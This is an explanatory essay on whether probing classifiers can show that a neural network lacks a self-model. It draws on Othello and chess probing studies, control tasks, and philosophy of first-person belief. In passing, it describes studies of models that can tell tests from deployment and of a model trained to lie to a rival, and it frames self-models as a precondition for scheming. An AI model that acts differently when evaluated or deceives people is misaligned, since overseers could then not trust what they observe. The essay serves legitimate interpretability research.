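# Using probes to establish that a neural network lacks a self-model

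## What does it mean for a network to lack a self-model?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to test whether they can read some property from it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to about 2015, when researchers began to check whether the numbers inside text-processing systems carried information about grammar and meaning. Researchers have since applied it to properties that matter for AI safety, including self-representation. A self-model is a network's representation of itself, or of its states, its outputs or their effects as its own. Some proposals for safe AI call for capable systems that lack a self-model.

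Suppose a team trains a probe to detect self-representation in a network that predicts text or solves scientific problems very well, and the probe does no better than guessing. The team would like to conclude that the network does not know it exists. The probe's score does not settle which kind of self-model they were looking for, or what they mean by saying the network lacks it.

### Activations and probes

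A neural network turns its input into numbers and transforms them in a series of steps, called layers. The numbers it computes on the way are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has its own list of numbers running through all the layers. Researchers call this list the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write its state after layer $\ell$ as a running total:

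$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the encoded input, $a_k$ is what layer $k$ adds by moving information between tokens, and $m_k$ is what it adds by processing each token separately. Because layers only add, what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

To train a probe, researchers run the finished network on many inputs for which they already know the answer to some question, and record the activations at one layer. The network itself stays frozen. They then fit a classifier to the recordings, and test it on inputs that it has not seen. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

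$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh_\ell + b)$$

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and converts the sums into probabilities. Training adjusts only the weights $W$ and biases $b$. An MLP probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network, so it can read encodings that no weighted sum can.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict a legal next move in Othello. They gave it only lists of moves, without the rules or a view of the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then trained linear probes on its activations, 512 numbers at each move, to classify each of the 64 squares as empty, "mine" (holding a disc of the player about to move) or "yours". On 1,000 held-out games, the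 probe at the best layer was right 99.6% of the time.

Whether such a figure is high depends on what score is possible without using anything the network has learned. Nanda and colleagues give two baselines. A probe on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, got about 35%. Naming the most likely colour for each square at each point in the game, without looking at any activations, got 61.8%. The second is the better comparison, since the first is hardly better than guessing among three answers. Sometimes the baseline changes how good a result looks. When Li, Hopkins and colleagues used linear probes to classify squares as black, white or empty, the best one was right on almost 80% of them, but the same kind of probe got about 73% from a random network.

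### Byrnes's definition

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a blog post he labelled preliminary brainstorming, Steven Byrnes (2019) explicitly suggested that a system might be capable without having a self-model. In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Byrnes calls a system self-unaware if its world model contains no "specially-flagged entities" that represent the system itself, any part of it, or any of its consequences. He thought such a system would be about as safe as anyone could hope for, because it could not scheme to protect something it had no concept of.

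Byrnes contrasts a self-unaware system with a traditional reinforcement learning agent, a program that acts, receives rewards, and learns which actions bring more of them. He writes that such an agent has a special concept of "its own actions" in its models. A self-unaware system lacks this flag, but it may hold any amount of information about itself, as long as it holds it in the same way as information about everything else. Byrnes imagines one running on a supercomputer in Mexico. It may have learned from news stories that an AI project is using that machine, and may even have read its own source code, without ever concluding that the project is "me".

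One commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but did not see "how we could tell in advance" whether a system would turn out to be one. The commenter thought two of Byrnes's three examples, a descendant of the language model GPT-2 and an algorithm modelled on the human cortex, could well become self-aware. A system can often predict the world better if it knows that it affects the world.

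Byrnes conceded a good deal. He withdrew his first example of a self-unaware system, which was any program that takes an input, does a deterministic computation and returns an output, because it was inconsistent with his own definition. He also corrected his remaining example, an idealised computer that searches through possible prediction programs for the one that best fits the internet. The computer only selects a program, so the example depends on whether the selected program is self-unaware, which he now called "not so obvious". Two years later, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, he wrote that the original "wasn't a great post".

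The same correction applies to neural networks. Engineers understand the training procedure, but the question is whether the network it produces has a self-model. Byrnes had hoped that one might formally verify self-unawareness by labeling some variables as world model and others as self-knowledge and keeping the two separate, but a trained network has no such labels. Probing looks attractive here because researchers don't have to predict whether the network will have a self-model. They can train it and then look inside, provided they know what to look for.

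### Five things that "self-model" can mean

The weakest candidate for a self-model is a self-relative variable, a quantity defined from the standpoint of whoever is acting. "Mine" and "yours" in the Othello network are examples, as are the inputs of the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Its engineers code pieces as the player's or the opponent's and turn the board so that the player's side is always in the same place. Neither case involves a concept of a network. In Othello, "mine" refers to the pieces of whoever moves next, so it changes colour every turn.

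A network may also represent its own future outputs. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the part of Leela that proposes a move from a single position without any outside search. They picked 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker version does not, and trained a probe to predict where the player's second move should land, after the opponent's reply. The probe was right 92% of the time, against 15% on a random copy of the network. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. However, the label for the 2024 probe was the best continuation in the puzzle, which is a fact about chess. Since Leela can be expected to play that continuation on puzzles it solves, the probe's accuracy doesn't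 show whether the network represents the strongest move or the move it will make itself.

A third sense concerns the network's own abilities. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters after they had read a question and before they began to answer. A linear probe trained on trivia questions predicted whether the answer would be correct, including on other knowledge datasets, and did so better than the confidence that the models expressed in words. However, a model's confidence does not always match its ability. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that the activations of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, just before it committed to an answer contained a richer confidence signal than either of two measures taken from its output. Those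 activations separated right answers from wrong ones only modestly, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's decisions to abstain followed the confidence signal, which therefore works like a self-assessment, though not a very accurate one.

Another kind of self-knowledge is knowing that one is an AI system in a certain situation, which safety researchers call situational awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes could separate test prompts from ordinary deployment prompts in all six models, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale at the best layer. But test prompts may simply read like tests, in which case the probes detected a property of the text. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides situational awareness into five progressive levels, from identifying oneself as an AI at the bottom to predicting one's own behaviour at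 the top. That order may suit language models, but it does not suit Leela, which has at least a rudiment of the top level and could not have the bottom one because its only input is chess positions.

In the most demanding sense, a system has a self-model only if it identifies a described system as itself. The philosopher John Perry illustrates this kind of identification in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and looked in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Perry argues that no description can replace the "I". Even the belief "John Perry is making a mess" would explain his stopping only if he also believed that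 he was John Perry. Byrnes's system in Mexico is like Perry before he realized that he was the shopper.

A probe that detects a representation of the Mexican AI project would succeed even on a system that meets Byrnes's definition, since the definition rules out only the flag. Fluent use of "I" is also weak evidence of a self-model. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) argues that a first-person statement is evidence about a machine only if its "I" refers to that machine, and finds that reports from models that have completed only their first phase of training don't meet this condition. Even after further training as an assistant, a small model asked for its own diary described a typical human day. The same model produced AI-style content in 12 of 25 entries when asked to write as a fictional AI, so it could write about AIs but did not connect this with "I".

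*Predictions & Self-awareness*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that there is little risk of a pure predictor connecting what it observes to itself. According to the post, an animal that passes the mirror test matches what it sees to an inborn sense of self, and a predictor that nobody has given such a sense has nothing to match its observations to. This assumes that training will not produce a sense of self on its own, which is roughly what the dispute with Byrnes was about.

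The Othello network shows that a network can have a self-model in one of the five senses and lack one in others. It represents the self-relative variable almost perfectly. It cannot know that it is an AI or recognise a description of itself, because its vocabulary is only 60 squares and no sequence of moves describes a computer. It also had no evident reason to represent its own later outputs or its own competence, because its training games consisted of random legal moves and its predictions never influenced them. The case that it lacks these last two is weaker, but it rests entirely on knowing what went into the network, and a probe adds nothing to it.

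Language models offer no such shortcut, because their training data includes text about language models. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in a conversation as the model's own message, the user's message, or a system instruction, and compared the activations. In 13 of 25 open models, the "own" version produced activations distinct from those of the other two. This difference follows the role that the conversation assigns to the text, whether or not the model wrote it. They also asked each model who had written the message, and only seven, all among the 13, recognised their own. Researchers studying one of the other six would report that it lacks a self-model if they only questioned it, but that it has one if they compared its activations.

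### Three claims of absence

Even with the sense fixed, "the network has no self-model" can still mean three different things.

Lacking a self-model can mean that the activations contain no information about the relevant property. Taken strictly, this means that no function of the activations, however complicated, predicts the property better than one could without them. In Belinkov's terms, the mutual information between the property and the activations is zero. This claim is very strong and often false for uninteresting reasons. In Othello, the list of moves determines the board state, so any network that preserves the moves also preserves the board state in some form. Even a random network preserves part of it, which is why probes on random networks can beat a constant guess.

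Saying that a network lacks a self-model can mean, more modestly, that a given probe cannot decode information about the network from its activations. This result applies only to the class of probes, set of labels, layer and amount of training data tested, and may change if any of these do.

Lacking a self-model can also mean that the network does not use information about itself, so altering that information would not change the output. A probe does not test this causal claim because it only reads the network's activations without changing them, and a network can carry information that no later step uses.

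A failed probe directly supports only the claim about the probe, not the other two. Researchers have often concluded more from it. Belinkov quotes one group that took low accuracy to suggest that the information is not represented, and another that concluded that it is not encoded, "or rather, not encoded in a useful way". Barez and colleagues list inferring "not encoded" from low accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing, because low accuracy can equally mean that the probe was too weak.

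Experiments on the Othello network show how a failed probe can lead someone to conclude wrongly that a network lacks a model. Linear probes for black, white and empty were wrong on more than a fifth of the squares at every layer, close to the error rate for a random network. MLP probes with the same labels were wrong on as few as 1.7%. Li, Hopkins and colleagues then altered the activations until the MLP probe reported that a disc had changed colour, and the network began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board. In these tests the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, against 2.7 without the alteration. The network was therefore using a representation of the board that the linear probes had failed to find.

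## What should a probe for a self-model be trained to predict?

The linear probes for Othello failed because researchers had trained them to predict the colour of each disc. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on the same network to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, the probes recovered the board almost perfectly. Researchers looking for a self-model can make the same kind of mistake in choosing a label. Unlike the Othello researchers, they also face the problem that the most obvious labels, such as "I am this network", have the same value on every input, so a probe cannot learn from them.

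### How the wrong label hid the Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs, and the trapped discs then flip. You can easily work out which squares are empty from a list of moves, since a square stays occupied once somebody has played there. The colour of a disc is much harder to work out, because it may have flipped several times.

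Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square of the board was black, white or empty. Their linear probes all had error rates above 20%, but their MLP probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. They concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation did not have "a simple linear form".

Nanda and colleagues used the same trained weights but labelled each disc relative to the player about to move. Black moves first, so they labelled black discs "mine" and white discs "yours" on odd-numbered moves, and did the reverse on even-numbered moves. Relabelling raised the best score of a linear probe from 75.0% to 99.6%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello network and found almost the same gap, 75.8% against 99.5%.

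To see why the label matters so much, compare the two ways of describing a disc:

| | Odd move (Black to play) | Even move (White to play) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mine" | black | white |
| "Yours" | white | black |

Colour is an exclusive-or of ownership and turn: knowing only one of them does not help to predict it, but knowing both settles it. Let $m$ be $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours", and let $t$ be $+1$ on odd moves and $-1$ on even ones. Suppose that a linear probe has only these two quantities to work with. It computes $\alpha m + \beta t + \gamma$ and answers "black" when the result is positive. To be right about both kinds of black disc it needs

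$$\alpha + \beta + \gamma > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -\alpha - \beta + \gamma > 0,$$

and adding these gives $\gamma > 0$. To be right about both kinds of white disc it needs

$$\alpha - \beta + \gamma < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -\alpha + \beta + \gamma < 0,$$

which gives $\gamma < 0$. No choice of weights satisfies all four. An MLP probe can combine $m$ and $t$ in its hidden units, so it can recover the colour.

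A linear rule could get three of the four cases right, but training does not produce such a rule. If the four cases are equally common, half of "my" discs are black and so are half of the discs on odd moves. The usual training loss is therefore lowest when the probe ignores both quantities and gives each colour a probability of one half.

The scores fit this explanation. In the data of Li, Hopkins and colleagues, always answering "empty" is right 52.95% of the time. A probe that knows exactly which squares are empty and tosses a coin for the colour of the rest should score

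$$52.95\% + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 47.05\% \approx 76.5\%.$$

Nanda's and Hazineh's linear probes scored just below this, and the best linear probe from Li, Hopkins and colleagues scored slightly above it, at 79.6%. Some of the difference may come from whose turn it is, because a player who has just moved has added a disc and flipped at least one, which makes that player's colour slightly more likely.

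To measure how accurate predictions based on this kind of partial knowledge can be, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on summaries of the moves that record who placed each disc but ignore all flips. The classifiers correctly labelled 80% of squares as black, white or empty, while a linear probe trained on the network's activations correctly labelled only 74%. The probe's score therefore gave no evidence that the network kept track of flips. When the labels were mine, yours and empty instead, the classifiers reached 81% and the linear probe 99%.

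The random-network baselines of the two original papers are not comparable. The baseline is about 73% for Li, Hopkins and colleagues and 35% for Nanda and colleagues. The second is worse than always answering "empty", so the two teams cannot have trained or scored these baselines in the same way.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network used the information their probe had found with the new labels. They took the direction in the activations that the probe associated with "mine" and added a multiple of it after each layer, so that the probe would classify one of the opponent's discs as "mine". They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 test cases, the steering reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, which was about as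 good as the more complicated edits that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had made with the MLP probe. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

The failure of the first linear probes suggests that the network had no linear code for black and white. If it had also stored each disc's colour in a separate direction, the exclusive-or would not have stopped the probes from finding it. But the network did have a linear code for the board, and it seems to have had only one. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that a probe on the fifth layer was 99.4% accurate, and that removing its directions and training a new probe reduced accuracy to 33%, which is chance for three equally likely answers.

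The new labels did not uncover a self-model, since "mine" refers only to the player about to move. Hazineh and colleagues explain that the network predicts moves for both sides in turn, and that whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the mover and which to the opponent. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses the labels "current" and "opponent", which are less likely to mislead. Nanda and colleagues took the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Black and white are natural categories for a person looking at the board, but the network didn't need them for its task. When choosing labels for a self-model probe, it may likewise be better to start from what the network needs for its task than from how people describe themselves.

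Yuan and Søgaard's later study, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), used almost no target labels. They trained seven language models on Othello and looked for a mapping that would align one model's activations with another's. After alignment without paired examples, the similarity between models ranged from 0.73 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. They regard this as stronger evidence for a learned board than the probes had given. But they measured it in models trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games those models still chose an illegal move more than a quarter of the time. Their method also cannot show whether the models represent "black" or "mine", because it can find that two models share a representation without identifying what it represents. A label-free search for self-models would have the same limitation.

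### Labels that never vary

Suppose that a team trains a probe on one network with the target label "I am this network". The label is true on every input. The probe can reach 100% accuracy by setting its weights to zero and its bias in favour of "true", without using the activations, and it would do equally well on an untrained network. Measuring information directly does not help. The mutual information between a label $Y$ and the activations $h$ is

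$$I(Y; h) = \mathrm{Ent}(Y) - \mathrm{Ent}(Y \mid h),$$

where $\mathrm{Ent}$ is the uncertainty about the label before and after someone sees the activations. For a constant label both terms are zero. In this strict sense the activations of every network contain no information about "I am this network", even if the network has a complete self-model.

Choosing better words for the label would not solve this. A frozen network computes its activations from its input $x$ and its weights $\theta$, so that $h = \Phi(x; \theta)$. Within one network $\theta$ never changes, and everything that varies in the activations comes from the input. Suppose that the network marked its whole internal activity as its own by adding the same vector $v$ every time. A linear probe would compute

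$$W(h + v) + b = Wh + (b + Wv),$$

and training would absorb $v$ into the bias. To be of use, a label has to vary with the input and still depend on the network.

Self-relative variables such as "mine" vary with the input, but they need not depend on the network. The Othello labels can be computed from the list of moves, and they would be the same for any other network that read those moves. A label such as "this network will answer this question correctly" depends on both the input and the network. However, questions that are hard for one network are usually hard for others, so the probe may learn to detect the question's difficulty instead. A better test set would contain questions that this network gets right and a comparable network gets wrong, and questions for which the reverse is true, so that general difficulty would be of little help in predicting the label. If the probe failed on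 this set, that would still be evidence only against a representation of competence. The network might still represent which messages are its own or what it will output next.

### Contrasts between self and other

Another way to make the label vary is to contrast the network with someone else. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) uses linear probes on Mistral-7B, an open language model, to predict whether a given agent believes a statement. The researchers used false-belief stories, in which a character's belief differs from the facts because something happens that the character does not know about. They treated the facts as the belief of the "self".

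That is a thin notion of self. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the self in these experiments is the model as omniscient reader of the story. Such a reader believes whatever is true in the story, so a model could pass by tracking the plot and what each character has seen. If a probe for the "self" label failed, the natural conclusion would be that the model had lost track of the plot.

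Li, Li and colleagues came closer by changing only the role that a conversation assigned to a text, so a difference in the activations cannot come from the wording. They also showed that the difference affects behavior when there is no question about authorship. In a number-guessing game, editing a few directions per layer changed which player's role a model took, the way they had predicted.

But the researchers had prepared the texts in advance, so the label "this network produced this text" was false for every text. In ordinary conversations, the network usually did write the messages in the assistant's position. A probe trained on such conversations could be detecting either the role or the authorship, and we could not tell which from its training data.

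Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, uses the term "perfect aliasing" for this situation, in which two labels agree on every training example, so the data don't determine which one the probe learns. Jayabahu trained a language model to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are always the same. A linear probe trained to read the true bit from conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe ranked nearly everything backwards, and someone could easily have concluded from this score that the model no longer represented the truth.

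When Jayabahu trained probes on both kinds of conversation, they scored 1.000 on the same activations. These probes also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement, but the activations clearly still contained the true bit. This bit is the exclusive-or of the required answer and the listener's role, just as colour in Othello is the exclusive-or of ownership and turn. A linear probe could still read it, presumably because this model, unlike the Othello network, represented the bit directly. The bit was given in the prompt, so the model may only have copied it from there.

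For self-models, the remedy is to separate role from authorship. Researchers could put text that the network generated in the user's position and text by someone else in the assistant's, and include enough of both in the probe's training data. If a probe for authorship failed on such data, the reason could not be that it had learned the role instead.

The formatting of the conversation can decide the result. Qwen3.8-27B's usual format adds an empty reasoning block to each of the model's earlier messages. Li, Li and colleagues found that, with this block, the model's own message was distinct from the others at all 64 layers. When they left the block out and let the model answer without reasoning, the message was distinct at only nine early layers, and the probability that the model claimed it as its own fell from 0.79 to 0.10. Their criterion requires the difference to appear beyond the first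 third of the layers, so in this second setup the same weights would have counted as lacking the mark.

Šekrst found something similar in much smaller models. When she gave trained assistants the same tasks without the chat format, they lost most of their characteristic self-descriptions, and the format had a larger effect than any rewording of the question. A negative result from one format may therefore reflect only the absence of the assistant character, which another format would have elicited.

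### Comparisons across networks

The label "I am network A" varies if the data come from several networks. A team could give the same texts to networks A and B, and label the activations "true" if they come from A and "false" if they come from B. But the label is still constant within each network. A and B differ in many ways that have nothing to do with self-representation, and a probe needs only one consistent difference to predict the label, such as an activation that is always a little larger in A. It would learn to recognise the checkpoint (the particular set of trained weights) and would score almost perfectly even if neither network had a self-model.

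It would help to have both networks read some passages about A and some about B, and to train the probe to predict the label "this passage is about me". The label is true when A reads about A and when B reads about B, and false in the other two cases. This is the same exclusive-or as in Othello, with network and topic in place of ownership and turn. A linear probe would fail if it could detect only which network it was reading and which network the passage described. To succeed, it would need the networks themselves to have computed whether the two matched. An MLP probe could succeed even if they hadn't, because it could combine the two clues itself.

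A failure of the linear probe would be hard to interpret, though, because A and B might represent "about me" in different directions, and then no single set of weights would fit both. There is no reason to expect unrelated networks to use the same directions. Versions of one network are easier to compare. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that probes for authorship transferred well between base models and their further-trained versions while the models were reading a text, but less well at the point where they formed an answer. The number of networks also matters more than the number of recorded activations, because a million activations from two networks still give only two examples of what it is to be a particular network.

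Training a separate probe for each network avoids mixing their activations, but then the probes differ as well as the networks. Jayabahu showed this problem with a single network and 14 versions of its instructions. When he trained a new probe for each version, using only conversations with allies, the scores on conversations with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. One fixed probe applied to all 14 versions scored between 0.875 and 1.000, so most of the apparent change had come from refitting the probe.

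### Knowing about a system and knowing that one is that system

A language model may know a great deal about language models, including itself, without having a self-model in the most demanding sense. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, David Lewis (1979) discusses Perry's case of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed description of the library, but still does not know who or where he is. He can keep learning about Lingens this way without learning that he is Lingens.

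Lewis then imagines two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis argues that each lacks a property he would have to ascribe to himself, such as living on the tallest mountain, and not another proposition, since they already know all the true ones.

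A third-person label expresses a proposition, which is true or false of a whole world $w$, so it can be written $f(w)$. A first-person label expresses a property, which may hold of one inhabitant of a world and not another, so it is written $g(w, s)$, where $s$ is whoever is thinking. In a probing experiment on a single network, $s$ is always that network, $s_0$, so $g(w, s_0)$ depends only on $w$, and every first-person label has the same value as some third-person label on every input. For example, if the network is Qwen3.8-27B, the labels "my answer will be correct" and "Qwen3.8-27B's answer will be correct" never differ. This aliasing is perfect, and more data from the same network cannot remove it. The label "mine" in Othello avoids the problem because $s$ is the player about to move, who changes every turn, but this also means that "mine" refers to the player rather than the network.

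Third-person knowledge can be mistaken for a self-model, as it could in Byrnes's system in Mexico. A probe trained to separate passages about Qwen3.8-27B from passages about other systems might work very well on that model, but it could work equally well on a different model trained on the same text.

A probe trained to predict a network's correct name can also produce a false negative, because a network might have the wrong name for itself, or none, and still treat certain outputs as its own. Perry imagines a similar case, in which he thinks of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, when in fact he has shaved and gone to a different supermarket. He can still believe, correctly, that he is making a mess.

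Philosophers disagree about how special first-person belief is. According to Ninan's *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, the received view is that it poses a challenge to theories of belief in general. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* quotes the sceptics Cappelen and Dever, who wrote in 2013 that "the entire topic is an illusion". Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that there are essential indexicals, at least in the sense he had in mind in 1979. The problem for probes arises whoever is right about theories of belief, as long as a system can have an accurate description of itself without connecting that description to its own behaviour.

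Lewis grants that Lingens can work out who he is if the books convince him that exactly one person is in his perceptual situation and that this person is Rudolf Lingens. The closest thing a language model has to a perceptual situation is its current input. Researchers could give the model a document describing two AI systems, one of which is currently answering a question about Othello, and then ask the model about Othello or about something else. The label "the first system is me" would then vary between conversations. But it would always have the same value as the third-person label "the first system is the one answering in this conversation", which a model could represent by matching the topic of the question to the topics in the document.

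Perry tells such beliefs apart by looking at what people do. In another of his examples, a professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting believes correctly that it starts at noon. At noon he is still in his office, and he gets up only when he begins to believe that the meeting starts now. The two beliefs concern the same meeting at the same time, but only the second explains why he moves. To find out whether a network treats a described system as itself, researchers would likewise have to change what the network represents about that system and see whether the network's own behaviour changes.

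## How powerful should the probe be, and which controls does a negative result need?

How powerful a probe should be depends on what researchers want to claim. The usual advice is to keep probes simple, which suits claims that a network represents a property. A large MLP probe may compute the property from other information in the activations, so its success is poor evidence that the network represents it. Claims that a network does not represent a property need a strong probe, because a weak one may miss information that the network has and uses, as the linear probes for black and white discs did. A team that follows the usual advice while looking for a self-model is therefore more likely to get a negative result even if the network has one.

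### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. They trained probes for this task on the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word in their corpus and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so "cat" might be tagged as a preposition throughout. They then trained the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags, and tested it on new sentences.

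ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

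All three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units also memorises most of the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Reducing it to 10 hidden units lowers its accuracy on the random tags by 12 points and barely lowers its accuracy on the real ones. Hewitt and Liang therefore recommend probes that score high on real labels and low on random ones.

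Measuring selectivity also prevented a false negative. The MLP probe tagged 97.0% of words correctly on ELMo's second layer and 97.1% on an untrained network. From accuracy alone, a researcher might have concluded that the second layer encodes nothing about parts of speech. But untrained networks preserve the identity of each word very clearly, and most words have one usual tag, so a probe can score well by memorising words. The linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, so it must have relied less on memorised words on the second layer. A probe's failure to beat a random-network baseline is therefore not enough to show that the information is absent.

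Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) repeated the control task on GPT-2, where an MLP probe learned 69.6% of the random tags, compared with 45.7% on an untrained copy of the model. Researchers therefore have to run the control on the same activations as the real task.

### What a control task adds to a negative result

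If a probe learns random labels well but fails to learn a self-label, it had more capacity than it needed. Researchers can then rule out some mundane explanations for the failure, such as a probe that is far too small, a bug in the training code, or activations recorded from the wrong place. They can't rule these out if the probe fails on both sets of labels.

A probe that can memorise labels may still be unable to generalise. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the best solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table that returns the tag the word had in the training data, or the most common tag if the word is new. To predict a self-label on new inputs, a probe may need to compute something that a lookup table can't. For example, a linear probe on 512 activations can fit any two-way labelling of 513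 points in general position, but it cannot compute the exclusive-or of two of those activations.

Low selectivity can come from a low score on the real task or a high score on the control, so it is not evidence of absence either. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) reports selectivity below 10% at one point in a vision-language model, and describes this as consistent with the activations there carrying no structure specific to the answer. But one of Hewitt and Liang's MLP probes was right 92.3% of the time on a task about sentence structure, and its selectivity was −0.7. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), selectivity for two properties of sentence structure was negative at every stage of training, although it rose steadily as the models learned. Researchers should report accuracy on the real task and on the control separately.

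The control also has to be learnable. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) describes probes on 13 models that chose among three answers. When the researchers shuffled the labels across examples, average accuracy fell to 0.332, which is chance. This is a good check for leakage from the training set to the test set, but it doesn't measure the probe's capacity, because no probe of any size could predict shuffled labels on new examples better than chance.

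To see what a suitable set of controls might look like for a self-relative variable, take the label "mine" for the disc on d4 in Othello. Both players' discs can occupy this square, and it is never empty, because the game starts with a disc there. If a probe for this label failed, researchers could train the same probe on three other sets of labels:

- **Shuffled within each move number.** They collect the real labels from all games at move 20, say, and shuffle them among those games. The score shows what a probe can gain from the move number alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this design for positions in a chain of reasoning.
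- **Memorised.** They toss a coin once for each of the 60 squares where a player can move, and label every position by the coin for the square just played. A probe can learn this by reading the last move and remembering 60 arbitrary answers.
- **Combined.** They label each position with the exclusive-or of whose turn it is and whether the corner h8 is occupied. The network has no evident reason to compute this, so a probe that predicts it in new games has probably combined the two facts itself.

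A linear probe would probably pass the memorised control and fail the combined one. The first Othello researchers could have learned from this that their linear probes might be failing on colour for the same reason. If an MLP probe passed both controls and still failed on "mine", that would be better evidence that the network lacks the feature, though passing the combined control would show only that the probe can learn this exclusive-or from this much data. For the label "I wrote this message" in a language model, researchers could shuffle labels within each conversational role, give each passage a random label that stays the same across several conversations, and use a label that combines role with topic.

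### Why the information is almost always there

Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for simple probes. If the purpose of probing is to measure the mutual information between a label $Y$ and the activations $h$, then every probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

$$I(Y; h) \ge \mathrm{Ent}(Y) - \mathrm{CE}_q(Y \mid h)$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}_q$ is the probe's average loss on new data. A better probe has a lower loss and gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the best one they can find, however complicated. A failed probe cannot establish strict absence, because a probe that only guesses gives a lower bound of zero, and mutual information is never negative.

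Their next argument uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem which states that no computation on $x$ can increase its information about $Y$. Since a network computes its activations from its input $x$, they cannot contain more information about $Y$ than the input does. If the network also never maps two different inputs to the same activations, then some function $\Phi^{-1}$ recovers the input from them, and the inequality applies in the other direction too:

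$$I(Y; x) = I(Y; \Phi^{-1}(h)) \le I(Y; h) \le I(Y; x)$$

The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about the label as the input does.

In 2020 Pimentel and colleagues had to assume that the activations are unique to each input, which they considered a mild assumption. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved it for decoder-only transformers, in which the activations at each token depend only on the text up to that token. For two different prompts $x$ and $x'$, they consider the squared distance between the activations at the last token as a function of the weights:

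$$D(\theta) = \lVert \Phi(x; \theta) - \Phi(x'; \theta) \rVert^2$$

The components of a transformer are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so $D$ is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of zero volume, which random weights have no chance of landing in. It is not zero for all weights, because one can construct weights that separate the prompts, for example by making an attention head attend to the first token where they differ. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that a step of gradient descent cannot move a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume, so training keeps the prompts apart.

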